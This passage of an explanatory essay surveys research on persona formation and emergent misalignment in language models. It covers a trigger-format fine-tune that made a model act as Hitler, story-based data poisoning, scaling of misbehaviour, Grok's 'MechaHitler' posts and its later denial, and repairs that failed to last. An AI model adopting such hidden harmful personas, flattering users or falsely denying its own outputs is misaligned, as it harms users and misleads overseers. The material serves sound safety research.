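The researchers mixed the 90 questions, which all asked for answers in an unusual format, with 3,000 ordinary examples. Afterwards, the model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. But when a question asked for the unusual format, it took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on unrelated topics. In the repeated experiment, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in that format.

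This resembles the cluster theory of names, because the training examples contained only descriptions, and one well-known person fit them all. The examples contained no chain of earlier uses, of the kind Kripke describes, to connect "I" with Hitler.

A filter that checks examples one at a time would miss this, just as a fact-checker could approve both true sentences in Castellow's false biography. To find the problem, the developer would have to read the answers together and ask whose life they describe.

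Training text can affect the Assistant even when the text is about other people. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one human character asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. After this training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

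The Assistant picked up habits more often from characters who resembled it. When helpful characters habitually brought up bees and dismissive ones brought up crows, the Assistant was more likely to bring up bees. It also learned more from characters at elite universities than from otherwise identical characters at less prestigious ones.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a sharper separation between roles and story characters inside Gemma 3 4B in *Many Are My Names*. They used sparse autoencoders to compare the model's activity when it answered as the Assistant, when it played a role such as a janitor or a dog, and when it wrote a story. The roles kept some of the features that produce Assistant-like behaviour, but the story characters lacked these features in the middle and late layers.

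The two findings may be compatible. A model can represent a story character separately while it writes, and training on the story can still change weights that the Assistant also uses. The studies used very different models, though, and nobody has tested this explanation.

### Predicting how far a persona spreads

The Hitler persona's harmful answers are an example of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. In the best-known case, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

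Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the amount of spread follows a fairly regular pattern. They trained five models to give unsafe advice on medicine or extreme sports, then asked about other subjects, such as cooking and home repairs. In separate experiments, they trained the models to flatter users excessively. For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to a line:

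Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts 50% to 0, about 84% to 1 and about 98% to 2. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. For example, if α is −1 and unsafe answers in the training subject rise from 50% to 98%, unsafe answers in the new subject rise from 16% to about 60% with a slope of 0.63, but only to about 40% with a slope of 0.37.

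Those two slopes come from models trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs. Updating only the first three layers produced the steeper slope, and updating only the last three produced the shallower one. Changing ordinary settings such as the learning rate mostly moved models along the same line, so it reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the intended behaviour. Restricting training to later layers made no such difference for flattery.

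The researchers also predicted the behaviour of a model they had left out of the calculation. The median R², a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. A developer could use the method to estimate how far the behaviour would spread in a new model, but would still need to test that model. The study used overtly unsafe or flattering answers, so it doesn't show whether a persona built from harmless biographical facts would follow the same pattern.

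### What the developer controls

A false belief about Castellow mostly affects what a model says about her, but a model's false belief about itself can also affect what it does, such as how it rates a job candidate or whether it approves its own replacement. This matters more when models work as agents, because a choice that was only text in these experiments could become an action.

The developer also has far more control over the text that shapes a model's representation of itself than Castellow has over the text about her. The developer writes the system prompt, chooses the example conversations for fine-tuning, and could use synthetic documents to teach the model about itself. It also knows the model's true name and version, so one sentence in the system prompt may be enough to fix a wrong name.

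Some questions about a model's self, however, may have no true answer to restore. Castellow was born in Whitby regardless of what a developer decides, but the developer partly decides whether a model's "I" means the weights or the character. According to Hao and Ho, OpenAI's published specification defines the assistant only as the participant the user talks to. Anthropic's specification treats Claude as a character that the network produces, but leaves open how the two are related. A model without an explicit definition may still learn one from its training text.

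Web search can also undermine the developer's control. The Intercept (2025) reported that in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in a series of antisemitic posts on X. Grok later denied that this had happened. Its denial is another reason to distrust a chatbot's account of itself, such as the one Starbuck cited in court.

The posts soon caused a second problem when users asked Grok 4 for its surname. According to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the web, with "undesirable results". In one case, the searches picked up a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". xAI also said that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a topic, it sometimes searched for the views of xAI or Elon Musk to align its answer with the company. xAI changed the system's prompts to address both behaviors.

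By this account, the surname came from a retrieval error like the one that attributed an accountant's conviction to the volcanologist Castellow. Unlike the web page in that case, which was about someone else, the meme was about Grok. The mistake was to treat a meme about an earlier output as a source for the system's name. Chatbots are unusually vulnerable to this because their errors can end up on web pages that they later retrieve. Changing the prompts was a sensible first response, since xAI's explanation gives no reason to think the problem was in the weights.

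### Repairs that worked, and some that didn't last

Early research suggested that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reported that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. They also found an internal direction for a "toxic persona" that influenced the misbehaviour more than any other direction they identified.

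*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models. Adjusting a single direction could make a well-behaved model give harmful answers up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned model close to its original behaviour. Harmful fine-tuning also suppressed features connected with the model's identity as an assistant. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

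This is good evidence that one internal change can alter a model's behavior across many topics, and that a small intervention can reverse it. Later studies cast doubt on how quickly such repairs work and how long they last.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that models seemed to recover almost immediately, but mainly because the harmful and harmless training examples differed in length. After removing this difference, the researchers could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. This is a reason to check the length of the examples behind the OpenAI result before concluding that a few hundred are enough for recovery, though it doesn't show that the result had the same flaw.

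Dubiński and colleagues found that some misbehaviour returned when a question resembled the original training data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no harmful answers on standard tests. When the researchers asked for answers as a Python string, 0.41% were harmful, about ten times the rate without this cue. Although that rate is low, a company with millions of users might still see many harmful answers.

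The hidden problem was much larger when the researchers mixed harmful and helpful examples in one dataset. When 20% of the dataset was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were harmful, but the share rose to 22% when the prompt resembled a coding task. Training on the harmful data first and then on the helpful data seems to have worked better than mixing the two, at least in this experiment.

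They also tried to prevent the Hitler persona with *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction during training to explain the unusual behaviour. They told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of ten training runs, the model stopped or nearly stopped identifying as Hitler in tests without a system prompt, even when the question asked for the unusual format. Restoring the instruction brought the persona back almost every time. In some runs, the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought it back. A differently worded inoculation worked better, and the persona returned only with instructions very close to the original.

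Blocking internal directions during training can also fail. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that prevents harmful fine-tuning from changing selected features in one layer. It worked well for one pass through the data, but with longer training the misbehaviour returned. Restoring the whole layer's original activity removed the misbehaviour, which suggests the method had left some important directions in that layer unblocked.

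Harmful fine-tuning may also do more than change a model's persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that it makes the model worse at representing different characters in general. Suppressing one toxic persona would not repair that loss. The evidence comes partly from questionnaires that models answered while playing various roles, and a repair would need to be tested the same way.

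A developer that knows which data caused the problem can test the model with the same subjects, formats and instructions. Someone who downloads a repaired model usually doesn't know what those were, so if they only ask a few questions about its name and values in an ordinary chat, they could miss a persona that returns when a user asks for Python code.
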